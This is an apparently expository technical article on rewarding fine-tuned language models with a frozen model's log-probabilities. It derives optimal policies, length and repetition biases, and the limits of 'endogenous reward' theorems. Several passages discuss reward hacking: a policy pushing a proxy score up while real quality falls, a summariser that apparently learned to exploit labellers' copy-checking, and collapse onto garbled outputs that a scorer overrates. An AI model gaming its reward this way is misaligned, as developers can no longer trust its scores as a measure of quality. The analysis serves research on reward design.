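# Language-model log-probabilities as a reward for fine-tuning, and how such rewards fail

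## How a frozen language model scores another model's output

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 of them in OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019). Given any sequence of tokens, it outputs a probability for each token that could come next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Chatbots write by repeatedly drawing a next token according to these probabilities and appending it to the text. A developer can also use the probabilities to score existing text, including text from a different model, and then use the score as a reward for training that other model. Such rewards don't require human raters, but they fail in characteristic ways.

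The probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks with every token. Practitioners therefore work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. A log-probability is zero for a certain outcome and negative for anything else, and more likely text has a log-probability closer to zero.

Most language-model training raises log-probabilities. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights to make a huge body of text more probable. Supervised fine-tuning does the same for a smaller set of chosen examples. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) writes its loss as minus the summed log-probability of each target response given its prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes its own responses instead of imitating target responses. A reward function scores each one, and the update makes high-scoring responses more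 probable and low-scoring ones less so.

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) use a common recipe in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. They sample several responses to the same prompt and subtract from each reward the average of the others. If four responses score −2.4, −2.9, −3.1 and −5.0, the first is about 1.27 above the average of the other three and the last is 2.2 below. These differences determine how strongly the update raises or lowers each response's probability. The absolute level of the rewards therefore hardly matters, because the update depends on how responses to the same prompt compare. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer, and the update applies to that reasoning too.

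### The standard reward, and what a likelihood reward replaces

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a model trained on people's judgements. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed labellers four continuations of a text and asked them to pick the best. They then trained a reward model to give the chosen continuation the highest score. The reward model was the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Five thousand comparisons were enough for two tasks about style, while summarisation took 60,000. The labels were expensive and noisy. On four-way comparisons for sentiment and for one of the summarisation tasks, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They agreed with the hired labellers less often than with one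 another.

The policy did not train on the reward model's score alone. Its full reward was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

where x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward model's score, π the policy and ρ a frozen copy of the language model from which the policy started. The second term charges the policy for making a response more probable than ρ does, and β sets the price. Take β = 0.1 and a response with r = 1.5. If its log-probability is −5 under ρ and −2 under the policy, the charge is 0.1 × 3 and the reward is 1.2. Averaged over the policy's own samples, the log-ratio is the KL divergence of the policy from ρ. This is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it depends on the order in which one takes the two. A model in the role of ρ is a reference policy.

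Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to encourage variety in the outputs and to keep the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their style tasks, they also needed it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because they had asked the labellers only about style. Lambert's regularly updated textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes a KL penalty of this form as still the most popular restraint in 2026.

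The restraint is there because a reward is a proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between what developers want, written r*, and the function they can compute the proxy gap. It defines reward hacking as training that shifts probability towards responses that maximise the proxy while the true objective gets worse. The usual course of this during a run is called over-optimisation. The proxy score keeps rising, while real quality rises for a while and then falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy scores better on the proxy even on new prompts, but a higher score no longer means a better response.

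The 2019 experiments probably include a case of this. The summarisers learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and labellers preferred the results even to summaries by human writers, though not to a baseline that just copied the first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy, in which case the policy had learned to exploit that test.

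Expanding the logarithm in the reward formula gives

R = r(x, y) − β log π(y|x) + β log ρ(y|x)

and the last term is a frozen language model's log-probability for the policy's output. RLHF has thus contained a small likelihood reward from the start, in the role of a brake. The rewards at issue here promote that term to the main objective. They drop r, along with the human comparisons and the training run that produced it, and put in its place a log-probability from a frozen scorer, meaning any language model whose weights stay fixed while its probabilities reward the policy. The reinforcement-learning loop stays as it was, often with its KL penalty.

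*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward methods, divides reward sources into human feedback and automated feedback, which includes AI judges, fixed rules and tools such as compilers. A frozen scorer is an automated source, but an unusual one, because its pretraining taught it to predict text, not to evaluate it. Whether prediction can stand in for evaluation is partly a mathematical question, about what a policy writes when it maximises such a score, and partly an experimental one.

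### From text to score

The procedure is short.

1. Join the task prompt and the policy's finished output into one sequence, split into the scorer's own tokens.
2. Run the scorer over the sequence once. At each position the network produces an internal vector, multiplies it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry, and converts the results into probabilities for the next token with the softmax function (exponentiate each, then divide by the total). *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives this in full.
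3. At each position in the output, look up the log-probability of the token that the policy actually wrote.
4. Leave out the prompt's tokens and add up the rest.

Summing the log-probabilities of the output's tokens gives its sequence log-likelihood. The sum leaves out the prompt's tokens because the reward needs the probability of the output given the prompt. Ziegler and colleagues write this as ρ(y|x) = ρ(xy) / ρ(x), the probability of the prompt and output together divided by the probability of the prompt. Scoring takes one pass because the whole text already exists, whereas generating it took one pass per token. Lambert's code for the KL penalty computes this sum under both the policy and the reference model, then subtracts one from the other. A laboratory that runs RLHF therefore already has nearly all the software it needs for a likelihood reward.

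Suppose the prompt is "What does the heart do?" and the policy has written "It pumps blood." The scorer might give these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| It | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| pumps | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| blood | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| . | 0.25 | −1.39 |

The product is 0.09 and the sum of the logarithms is −2.41. Dividing by four tokens gives a mean of −0.60. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean with its sign reversed, here 1.83, so the scorer's average uncertainty was about the same as in a choice among 1.83 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. More than half of the penalty in this example comes from the full stop, presumably because the scorer gave a good deal of probability to a longer sentence ("blood around the body"). The full stop is correct, but an improbable token lowers the score whether or not it is an error.

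The sum and the mean can also disagree. Adding a fifth token with probability 0.9 lowers the sum to −2.51 but raises the mean to −0.50. Every extra token lowers the sum, whereas a predictable enough token raises the mean. Developers have to choose between the two, and their choice builds in a preference about length that they may not have intended.

A developer can also choose when to give the reward. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, distinguish rewards for a complete response from rewards for each reasoning step or each token. Most scores exist only for complete responses, so the algorithm has to determine which of several hundred tokens contributed to the score. A log-likelihood is a sum over tokens, so a developer can split it into rewards for individual tokens or steps.

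The scorer can be given a different prompt from the policy. A developer can put extra text c before the prompt x, such as an instruction ("Answer as a cardiologist would for a worried patient"), a worked solution or a critique. The score is then the sum of log q(yₜ | c, x, y₍₁…ₜ₋₁₎) over the output's tokens, where q is the scorer and yₜ is the t-th token. The policy is never given c, but its outputs receive higher rewards when the scorer assigns them higher probability given c.

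*From Given to Gathered Evidence* (2026), on training models for medical reasoning, describes such a scheme, in which three models process the same case. A fixed snapshot of the policy receives the history plus a hint available only during training, and its probabilities are used to score the response. The policy under training and a frozen reference model, which supplies the penalty, receive only the ordinary history. The hint must come before the response and must not contain tokens from later in the response.

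Hidden text gives the developer some loose control over which responses a frozen model scores as likely. In *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026), one model wrote feedback on responses, and a frozen open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, computed how probable each response was with that feedback in its context. Some of the scores are log-ratios, the log-probability of a response in a favourable context minus its log-probability in an unfavourable one. The subtraction cancels whatever the two contexts share, but not differences in phrasing. In one pair of templates, the favourable one contained instructions and the unfavourable one contained explicit near-miss values. The paper warns that this contrast may reflect the templates' wording as well as the mathematics they were meant to test.

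### Which probability to reward

So far, the scored tokens have been the policy's own. The policy's output can instead be part of the scorer's context while the scorer predicts other tokens, which gives two more kinds of reward computed in the same way.

| Reward | What it needs besides prompt and output | Who sets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the output itself | Nothing; hidden instructions are optional | The writers of the scorer's training text, and the author of any instructions |
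| Likelihood of a known answer after the output | A reference answer for every prompt | Whoever wrote the reference answers |
| Probability of a judge's verdict token | A question for the judge, usually with rating instructions | The author of the instructions, as the judge model applies them |

Researchers first used the log-probability of the output itself to measure fluency. *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions* (2020) rewarded a question-writing system with the negative perplexity of its questions under a pretrained language model, so "It pumps blood." would have earned −1.83. Perplexity is still a standard measure of fluency when nobody trains on it. For example, *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) reports the perplexity of its generated text under GPT-2 Large, along with a separate measure of word variety.

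The score reflects factual plausibility as well as fluency. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) gives the example of a template stating that Albert Einstein won some award in some year for some contribution. Once the blanks are filled in, the sum of the probabilities at those positions measures how well the claim agrees with what the model absorbed in pretraining. A policy can then learn by reinforcement to produce the most plausible claims. But the score still measures agreement with a corpus, and because both common phrasing and familiar facts raise it, a high score alone doesn't show which was responsible.

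When the correct answer is known, the reward can be the probability of that answer given the policy's chain of thought. *GeneralThinker* (2026) takes a sampled response, keeps the text up to the box that holds the final answer, replaces the policy's answer with the reference answer and feeds the edited text back into the model. The reward is the summed log-probability of the reference answer's tokens, which rises when the reasoning leads towards that answer. In this method, and in the work of Kwiatkowski and colleagues, the scorer is the current policy and so changes during training, but a frozen model could be used instead.

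Kwiatkowski and colleagues compare several ways to turn these token probabilities into a reward. If the reference answer had the four probabilities in the table above, its log-probability would be −2.41, its per-token log-probability −0.60, its plain probability 0.09 and the average of its token probabilities 0.61. The plain probability equals the average reward from sampling an answer and scoring it 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, without the noise of sampling. It becomes useless for long answers. Two hundred tokens at 0.6 each have a joint probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, which gives the policy almost nothing to learn from, whereas the log-probability is a manageable −102.

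The method needs no checking program, so it extends to tasks such as proofs and essays, for which people have written good answers but no software can mark new ones. However, the score depends on the wording of the reference answer, so reasoning that leads to an equally correct answer in other words can score poorly. Reasoning can also score well if it makes the reference answer likely for a bad reason.

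The third kind of score is the probability the scorer assigns to a particular reply when prompted for a verdict. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) gave a judge model a text, two candidate responses, a description of the task and a closing line such as "Preferred Response=". They took the log-probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" and converted them to probabilities that summed to one. A result of 0.6 against 0.4 carries more information than a bare choice of "1". In one version, the judge first wrote out its reasons, and they appended these to the prompt before reading the probabilities.

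Lee and colleagues used those preferences to train a reward model, as one would with human preferences. Their second method uses no reward model. The judge rates a single response from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, each weighted by the probability the judge gives it, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. If the judge puts 0.3 on "7", 0.5 on "8" and 0.2 on "9", the average is 7.9, or about 0.53 after a linear rescaling.

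The same idea applies to models that take video as input. *TOPReward* (2026) shows such a model a robot's movements, states that they complete a given task, and uses the log-probability of the token "True" as the reward. It uses "True" because that word separated successes from failures most clearly among those tested. The paper also reports that putting the question in the model's usual chat format could make the reward substantially worse. The probability of a verdict therefore depends on details of the prompt's wording and format that are unrelated to the response being judged.

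When the judge gives a verdict, the developer can at least state the standard in words. Lee and colleagues tried two task descriptions, the longer of which resembles the guidelines given to human annotators. But how the judge applies those words depends on its training, and Wang and colleagues point out that the reward inherits the judge's blind spots and its biases about language. The policy's output is also part of the judge's input, so anything in it that raises the probability of the right token raises the reward, whether or not the developer had it in mind.

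## What the mathematics says a likelihood reward will produce

For a single prompt, suppose the policy π can give any probability to any output. The reward for output y is log q(y), where q(y) is the probability a frozen scorer gives to y. The training objective then has an exact optimum that can be found in a few lines of algebra. Its shape depends mostly on the terms in the objective other than the reward.

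A case with three possible outputs can be checked by hand. The scorer gives outputs A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so their rewards are −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. A reference policy ρ gives the same outputs probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

### Three optima

With no restraint, the policy maximises the average of log q over its own outputs. An average can't exceed its largest member, so the best policy always writes A, the scorer's most likely output, and gets an average reward of −0.69. Copying the scorer's distribution would get only −1.03. Under any reward with a single highest-scoring output, the best unrestrained policy always produces that output. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse and distinguishes it from reward hacking, because it would happen even if the reward captured human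 preferences perfectly.

Korbak and colleagues grant that there is a case for saying a translation system needs only the best translation, but they favor keeping the full distribution because it also carries information about the model's uncertainty and because the single likeliest output is often poor. The second reason matters more here, since an unrestrained likelihood reward selects the single likeliest output.

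The second case adds an entropy bonus. Entropy, −Σ π(y) log π(y), measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. With a weight of 1, the objective becomes

Σ π(y) log q(y) − Σ π(y) log π(y) = −Σ π(y) log( π(y)/q(y) ) = −KL(π‖q)

which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states as a lemma. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so the optimum is the scorer's own distribution. Always writing A still earns −0.69, but copying the scorer now earns 0. The weight matters, though. A bonus of weight w has its optimum at q raised to the power 1/w and rescaled to sum to one, so a weight of 0.1 would put A at 0.994.

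In the third case the restraint is a KL penalty of weight β towards the reference policy, as in RLHF. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) goes through the derivation for a general reward. The probabilities must sum to one, so a Lagrange multiplier c enters the objective. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

log q(y) − β( log( π(y)/ρ(y) ) + 1 ) + c = 0

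and therefore

π*(y) ∝ ρ(y) · q(y)^(1/β)

For β = 1, the products are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.06, and dividing by their sum gives the third row below. For β = 0.1, the products use the tenth powers of the scorer's probabilities.

| Restraint | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy bonus, weight 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.985 | 0.015 | 0.0002 |

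At β = 1 the policy still writes B most often, because the reference did. A becomes the most common output once β falls below about 0.56.

Korbak and colleagues read this formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence, and the optimum as the posterior. With a likelihood reward the evidence is q(y)^(1/β). Setting β = 1 therefore multiplies the two models' probabilities together, while β = 0.1 raises the scorer's probability to the tenth power, as though ten independent scorers had agreed. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that any policy's shortfall from the best achievable objective equals β times its KL divergence from π*, so maximising the objective is the same as minimising that divergence. Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian reading to distinguish a badly chosen target from a failure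 to reach it. Collapse at a small β comes from a badly chosen target, so better optimisation makes it worse.

Does a KL penalty prevent collapse, then? *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that it does, in the sense that every output the reference can produce keeps a probability above zero. Output C in the last row satisfies that condition at about 0.00015. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) gives the more useful bound. If the best output leads every other by at least Δ in reward, its optimal probability is at least

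ρ / ( ρ + (1 − ρ) · exp(−Δ/β) )

where ρ is its probability under the reference. For A, with Δ = 0.51 and β = 0.1, this is 0.976. The ratio Δ/β decides the matter, and nothing about the penalty's form keeps it small. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the cause in the expected-reward objective itself, which the penalty only opposes, so that developers have to tune β carefully.

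Often the scorer and the reference are the same frozen model, and the optimum is then proportional to q^(1 + 1/β). *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) derives this result and calls the process sharpening. For the three outputs, β = 1 raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.66, and β = 0.1 raises it to 0.996. The effect compounds over a long text. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, each chosen independently with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The most likely text has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹ under the scorer and 0.69 at the optimum for β = 0.1.

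The optimum shows the direction in which training pushes the policy, but a run may stop well short of it. Huang and colleagues prove that finding a model's likeliest response is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no known method solves every instance efficiently, although computing the probability of a given response is easy. Picking the likeliest token at each step can miss the likeliest response. Suppose that "The" opens a text with probability 0.6 and leads to ten equally likely endings, while "It" has probability 0.4 and leads to one particular ending nine times in ten. Picking token by token starts with "The", but the likeliest text starts with "It" and has probability 0.36, against 0.06 for each text starting with "The". Near-ties are another obstacle, because training must optimise the reward very precisely to separate two outputs with almost equal probabilities. Training also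 needs more samples when the likeliest response is rarer under the starting model.

### Reverse KL divergence as a reward

The entropy-bonus case is the basis of on-policy distillation, which trains a student model on its own outputs using a teacher's token probabilities as the signal. The reward for each token is its log-probability under the teacher minus its log-probability under the student. *D²-OPD* (2026) shows that this reward, averaged over the student's choices, equals the negative of the reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖q).

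Reverse KL averages over the policy's outputs, while forward KL, KL(q‖π), averages over the scorer's. Lambert points out that supervised fine-tuning minimises forward KL, whereas KL-penalised reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL. The two have the same optimum if the student can copy its target exactly, but differ if it can't. A policy that never writes C and keeps A and B in proportion has a reverse KL of only 0.22 from the scorer, but an infinite forward KL, because the scorer sometimes writes C. Forward KL pushes a limited model to cover everything in the target. Reverse KL lets it settle on part of the target, so a smaller student can lose variety even under the restraint that aims at an exact copy.

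Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, rewrite the same objective by adding and subtracting the log-probability under a third model ρ:

−KL(π‖q) = average of log( q(y)/ρ(y) ) − KL(π‖ρ)

The right-hand side is a log-ratio reward with a KL penalty of weight 1. Since ρ cancels, any model can take that place. It stops cancelling when the reward has a weight λ other than 1 (which is the same as a penalty of weight 1/λ). The optimum, which *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) gives with its normalising constant, is then

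log π*(y) = λ log q(y) + (1 − λ) log ρ(y) − log Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Values of λ between 0 and 1 land between the reference and the scorer. Above 1, the policy overshoots the scorer in the direction that leads away from the reference. With λ = 2, the three outputs get about 0.80, 0.115 and 0.085, so A ends up well above the 0.5 that the scorer itself gives it. Yang and colleagues do this on purpose, in the hope that whatever made the teacher better than the reference continues past the teacher.

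### Sums, averages and length

Real outputs vary in length, and length can dominate a summed log-probability. If the scorer in the earlier example of 100-token texts also assigns a probability of one in a thousand to ending the text immediately, the empty output scores −6.9 and the best full-length text scores −69, so an unrestrained policy should write nothing.

A KL penalty of weight 1 doesn't help if the scorer is also the reference. The optimal policy then gives each output a probability proportional to the square of its probability under the scorer. The square for the empty output is 10⁻⁶, while the squares for all the 100-token texts add up to about 10⁻⁴². Almost all of the probability therefore goes to the empty output, even though this penalty weight looked mild when every output had the same length. The entropy bonus of weight 1 does solve the problem, because its optimum is the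 scorer's own distribution, in which the empty output has a probability of one in a thousand. Each long text is improbable, but there are very many of them, and the bonus rewards spreading probability across many outputs.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove a version of the short-output bias in *Beyond Imitation*. If the end-of-text token is at least as probable as any other token in most of the contexts the policy reaches, delaying it can only lower the expected sum of log-probabilities. The example shows that the bias can arise under much weaker conditions. When they trained policies on the plain sum, the policies mostly did worse than the models they started from.

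Dividing by the number of tokens removes this incentive but creates an incentive to repeat, because repetition in a context generally makes further repetition more predictable. Suppose the policy writes "It pumps blood." ten times and the scorer gives every repeated token a probability of 0.99. The mean log-probability rises from −0.60 to −0.07, close to the maximum of zero. Once in a loop, the policy can keep raising its mean by continuing, up to the length limit. Averaging also changes the optimal policy. For an output of T tokens, the scorer's probability q now enters as q^(1/(βT)), so at β = 0.1 the exponent for a 200-token text is 0.05, compared with 10 for the summed reward. The same β therefore restrains an averaged reward much more strongly, and the restraint grows with length.

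### What subtracting a second model repairs

The log-ratio reward credits a token only when it is more probable under the scorer than under a second model. Ordinary predictability largely cancels, because a common word after a common phrase has a high probability under both models, and a rare but correct name has a low probability under both. Token rewards can be positive, so an extra token no longer lowers the total reward by default.

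Li, Vu and colleagues score text with a fine-tuned model and subtract the score from a checkpoint saved halfway through the same fine-tuning run. Their reward therefore measures what the model gained in the second half of the run. In one example, they took a correct solution to a problem about overtime paid at 1.2 times the regular rate and changed the 1.2 to 2.2. The wrong digit received a low reward, while the rewards for the surrounding tokens stayed roughly the same. A summed likelihood tends to hide this kind of detail, though this is a single example.

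The subtraction replaces the bias towards short outputs with a mild bias towards long ones at the start of training, although they write that it cancels the length bias. A sum of log-ratios is neutral about length only if the log-ratio per token averages zero. In their method the policy starts as a copy of the scorer, so its average log-ratio per token is the KL divergence of the scorer from the checkpoint. That can't be negative, so longer outputs get more reward on average.

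A more serious weakness is that the ratio does not account for how improbable an output is in absolute terms. Suppose the three outputs are joined by a garbled string with a probability of 10⁻⁶ under the scorer and 10⁻⁹ under the second model. Its log-ratio is 6.9, compared with 0.92 for output A, which has probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. Maximising the reward without a restraint therefore selects the garbled string. With a KL penalty towards the second model, the outcome depends on the weight λ from the formula above. At λ = 1, the string's probability is still about one in a million. At λ = 4, which corresponds to β = 0.25, it is more than 99%. This can happen even if neither model is badly wrong, as long as their probabilities for a very unlikely output differ by a large factor. The tails of their distributions are where the models have had the least training data to bring their probabilities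 together.

The subtraction also doesn't prevent collapse, which now happens onto the output with the highest ratio instead of the likeliest one. The ratio still doesn't measure quality. If the fine-tuning data made the scorer wordier or more deferential than the checkpoint, the ratio rewards those traits along with any gain in accuracy. The choice of second model determines which traits are rewarded, and it is separate from the choice of anchor for the KL penalty. One method that *D²-OPD* describes subtracts an earlier version of the teacher but anchors the penalty at another model, so neither the teacher nor its earlier version alone determines the target.

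### The endogenous reward

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that log q is more than a convenient number to maximise. They claim that any model trained on next-token prediction already contains a reward function, which they call the endogenous reward, and that developers can extract it without further training.

The argument comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour, rather than for behaviour that earns a given reward. For text, the state s is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action a is the next token. A Q-function gives the total future reward of taking an action now and acting optimally afterwards. The "soft" version adds an entropy bonus of weight α to the future reward. The argument has four steps.

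1. With the entropy bonus, the optimal policy is a softmax of the Q-function: π(a|s) is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α).
2. An existing method, inverse soft Q-learning, looks for the Q-function whose softmax gives the expert's recorded actions the highest likelihood.
3. Next-token prediction looks for logits (the numbers that a language model puts through the softmax) whose softmax gives the training text the highest likelihood. The two problems are identical, so the logits are a valid soft Q-function.
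4. Subtracting the value of the next state from Q recovers the reward. The value of a state is V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α), where the sum runs over the vocabulary.

Since α log π(a|s) equals Q(s,a) − V(s), the recovered reward for a token is

r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

where s′ is the state after the token. Here is the earlier sentence again, with α = 1 and some made-up state values.

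| Token | Log-probability | V before | V after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | −0.69 | 5 | 4 | 0.31 |
| pumps | −0.22 | 4 | 6 | −2.22 |
| blood | −0.11 | 6 | 3 | 2.89 |
| . | −1.39 | 3 | 0 | 1.61 |

The rewards add up to 2.59, which is the sequence log-likelihood, −2.41, plus the initial value of 5. Every value in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel (a telescoping sum). That leaves the log-likelihood (times α) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Training compares responses to the same prompt, so that term cancels too. For complete responses, the endogenous reward is therefore equivalent to the ordinary likelihood reward, and the derivation adds a justification for using it.

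It adds less at the level of single tokens. Adding a constant to every logit in one context shifts V but leaves all the probabilities there unchanged, so next-token training does not determine the state values. A model with identical predictions could have had quite different numbers in the last column of the table. This is harmless when the rewards are summed without discounting, because the values cancel. But Li, Xu and colleagues multiplied each successive token's reward by a further factor of 0.95 (0.93 with a small floor on one benchmark). With a factor of 0.95, the tenth token's reward has 63% of the weight of the first, and the hundredth has 0.6%. The values then no longer cancel, so the theorems about the plain sum don't strictly cover the reward they used. Li, Vu and colleagues also tried discounting but got their best results without it.

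Li, Xu and colleagues also present verdict probabilities as a special case, in which the prompt is the response followed by a question such as "Is the answer correct?" and the output is the single token "Yes". This case fits only loosely, because the leftover term depends on the prompt, which here contains the response, so the term differs between the responses being compared. They omit the term from the formula at this point.

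Li, Vu and colleagues reached the same equivalence at about the same time. In their version, supervised fine-tuning is inverse Q-learning with no discounting and no extra regulariser on the reward. The fine-tuned model's log-probability then equals the task reward plus differences in state value, and adding such differences to a reward does not change which policy is optimal. *LC-ERD* (2026) rederived the identity and built a training method on it, describing the recovered reward as a measure of the data's logical consistency. The derivation does not support a description that specific, because the recovered quantity is likelihood and illogical text can be likely.

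### How much the bounds guarantee

Li, Xu and colleagues assume that a true reward r* exists and that the expert who wrote the training text is optimal for it, with the entropy bonus included. Let ε be the largest gap, over all contexts and tokens, between the expert's log-probability and the model's. Under these assumptions, for responses of length H, the probability of preferring one response to another differs between r* and the endogenous reward by at most αHε/2. This follows because each response's total log-probability is off by at most Hε, so the difference between two responses is off by at most 2Hε, and the sigmoid function that turns a difference in reward into a preference probability has a slope of at most 1/4.

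Pan and colleagues' first assumption is that the training data consist of near-optimal expert demonstrations. This sounds false for text from the open web, but some reward r* always satisfies the assumption formally. Any writer who gives every token some probability is optimal for a reward equal to the logarithm of that writer's own probabilities. If the "expert" is everyone whose writing went into the corpus, r* measures how likely those people are to write a given text. A widespread misconception then gets a high r*, and a scorer that also rates it highly is accurate by the theorem's standard. The theorem is informative about quality only to the extent that the training text was good, which is more plausible for a small set of selected answers than for a pretraining corpus. Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, warning that a model could reward itself for false or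 harmful outputs that match its learned patterns.

The second assumption, that ε is small, is very demanding. Two preference probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so a bound above 1 is uninformative. With α = 1 and responses of 500 tokens, the bound reaches 1 at ε = 0.004. For the bound to be informative, the model's probability for every token in every context would have to be within 0.4% of the expert's, including for tokens that a human would almost never write. At ε = 0.01, which would still be very accurate, the bound is 2.5. Next-token training lowers the average error on human text, but this doesn't limit the largest error. Reinforcement learning also trains the policy to produce text that the scorer overrates, which leads it into contexts that never occur in human text.

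A well-calibrated model would generate text with the same entropy per word throughout. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) showed how a small error in a model can grow into a large error in the entropy of its long generations, and found this drift in GPT-2. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, 2025) measured models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and found that larger ones accumulate this error at about the same rate as smaller ones. This evidence is indirect, since neither paper measured ε. But if errors build up when a model continues its own text, and scale barely slows them, ε is unlikely to stay small over hundreds of tokens of machine-written text.

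Li, Vu and colleagues offer a different guarantee. If an update raises the return under the proxy reward by m, the return under the true reward changes by at least

m − 2H · (largest error in the proxy reward for any token)

This bound also loosens with length. For 500 tokens and a maximum error of 0.01, the proxy return must rise by more than 10 before the bound guarantees any improvement in the true return. The guarantee also fits the paper's method poorly, because the method trains on the log-ratio. Even if the scorer's log-probability were the true reward, subtracting the checkpoint's log-probability would introduce an error as large as the amount subtracted, which is large for any token the checkpoint rates as unlikely. The paper also shows that the error in a recovered reward is at most a constant times the error in the policy, but this result requires a strongly convex regulariser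 on the reward. The equivalence with fine-tuning assumed no such regulariser, so the two results don't combine to give a guarantee for an ordinary fine-tuned model.

Such bounds describe worst cases, so a reward can work well even when its bound guarantees nothing. The endogenous reward did respectably on benchmarks of preference judgements. That is a reason to test likelihood rewards, but the theorems don't predict the results.

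### From quadratic to linear

Li, Xu and colleagues compare the base model, which imitates the expert directly, with a policy that maximises the endogenous reward they extract from the base model. Relative to the expert, the base model's loss of true reward is at most of the order H²ε, and the second policy's is at most of the order Hε. They attribute the difference to compounding errors, because an imitator that makes one mistake enters an unfamiliar context and makes more, while reinforcement learning on a recovered reward corrects this. They describe the result as the first theoretical proof that reinforcement learning is effective for language models.

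Both results are upper bounds, so a smaller bound for one policy doesn't mean that it actually loses less. The quadratic bound is also looser than necessary. If log-probabilities are off by at most a small ε at every token, the KL divergence is at most about ε² per token and about Hε² over the whole response. By Pinsker's inequality, the base model and the expert then differ by at most about ε√(H/2) in the probability of any set of responses. The proof assumes a reward between 0 and 1 per token, so the base model loses at most about H^1.5 · ε/√2. For 500 tokens, that reduces its bound from about 177,000ε to 7,900ε, compared with 1,000ε for the reinforcement-learning policy when α = 1. Most of the original gap between the two policies' bounds therefore came from the looseness of the quadratic bound, though some of the gap remains.

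Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, had already asked whether quadratic growth is inherent in imitation. They count the demonstrations a learner needs, whereas Li, Xu and colleagues take the error per token as given, so the results don't correspond exactly. Foster and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed for imitation with the usual log-probability loss grows only linearly if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the model uses the same parameters at every position, as language models do. If the expert varies, as human writers do, the worst case is quadratic, even for learners that can consult the expert during training.

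That lower bound applies to any policy trained on a score derived from the same demonstrations. The two results don't contradict each other because they rest on different assumptions about the reward. Foster and colleagues allow rewards unrelated to how often the expert chooses an action. Li, Xu and colleagues assume that the expert's probabilities follow from the reward, so a more probable response is better by construction.

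The remaining gain depends on the two halves of the theorem using different objectives. The expert is optimal with an entropy bonus, but the final policy maximises the recovered reward without one. If the bonus is restored, the best policy is the scorer itself, which is the second of the three optima, and training changes nothing. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves a general form of this. When the reward is a sum of a policy's log-probabilities, reinforcement learning with an entropy term leads to the same policy that maximum-likelihood training would have found directly. The paper also notes that passing data through a reward model can lose information, and that sampling from the policy can't create any.

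Without the bonus, the final policy collapses onto the likeliest output, and the three-output example shows how such a policy can satisfy the theorem. Suppose the base model matches the expert perfectly, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and C, so that ε is zero and there are no errors to compound. Maximising the reward still moves all the probability to A. Under r*, this policy scores −0.69 and the expert scores −1.03 (leaving out the constant for the prompt), because r* is the expert's log-probability and the expert sometimes writes B or C, which are less likely. The collapse is therefore the improvement described in the theorem. Whether it is an improvement for a reader depends on whether B and C were mistakes or legitimate alternatives, and r* doesn't distinguish between the two.

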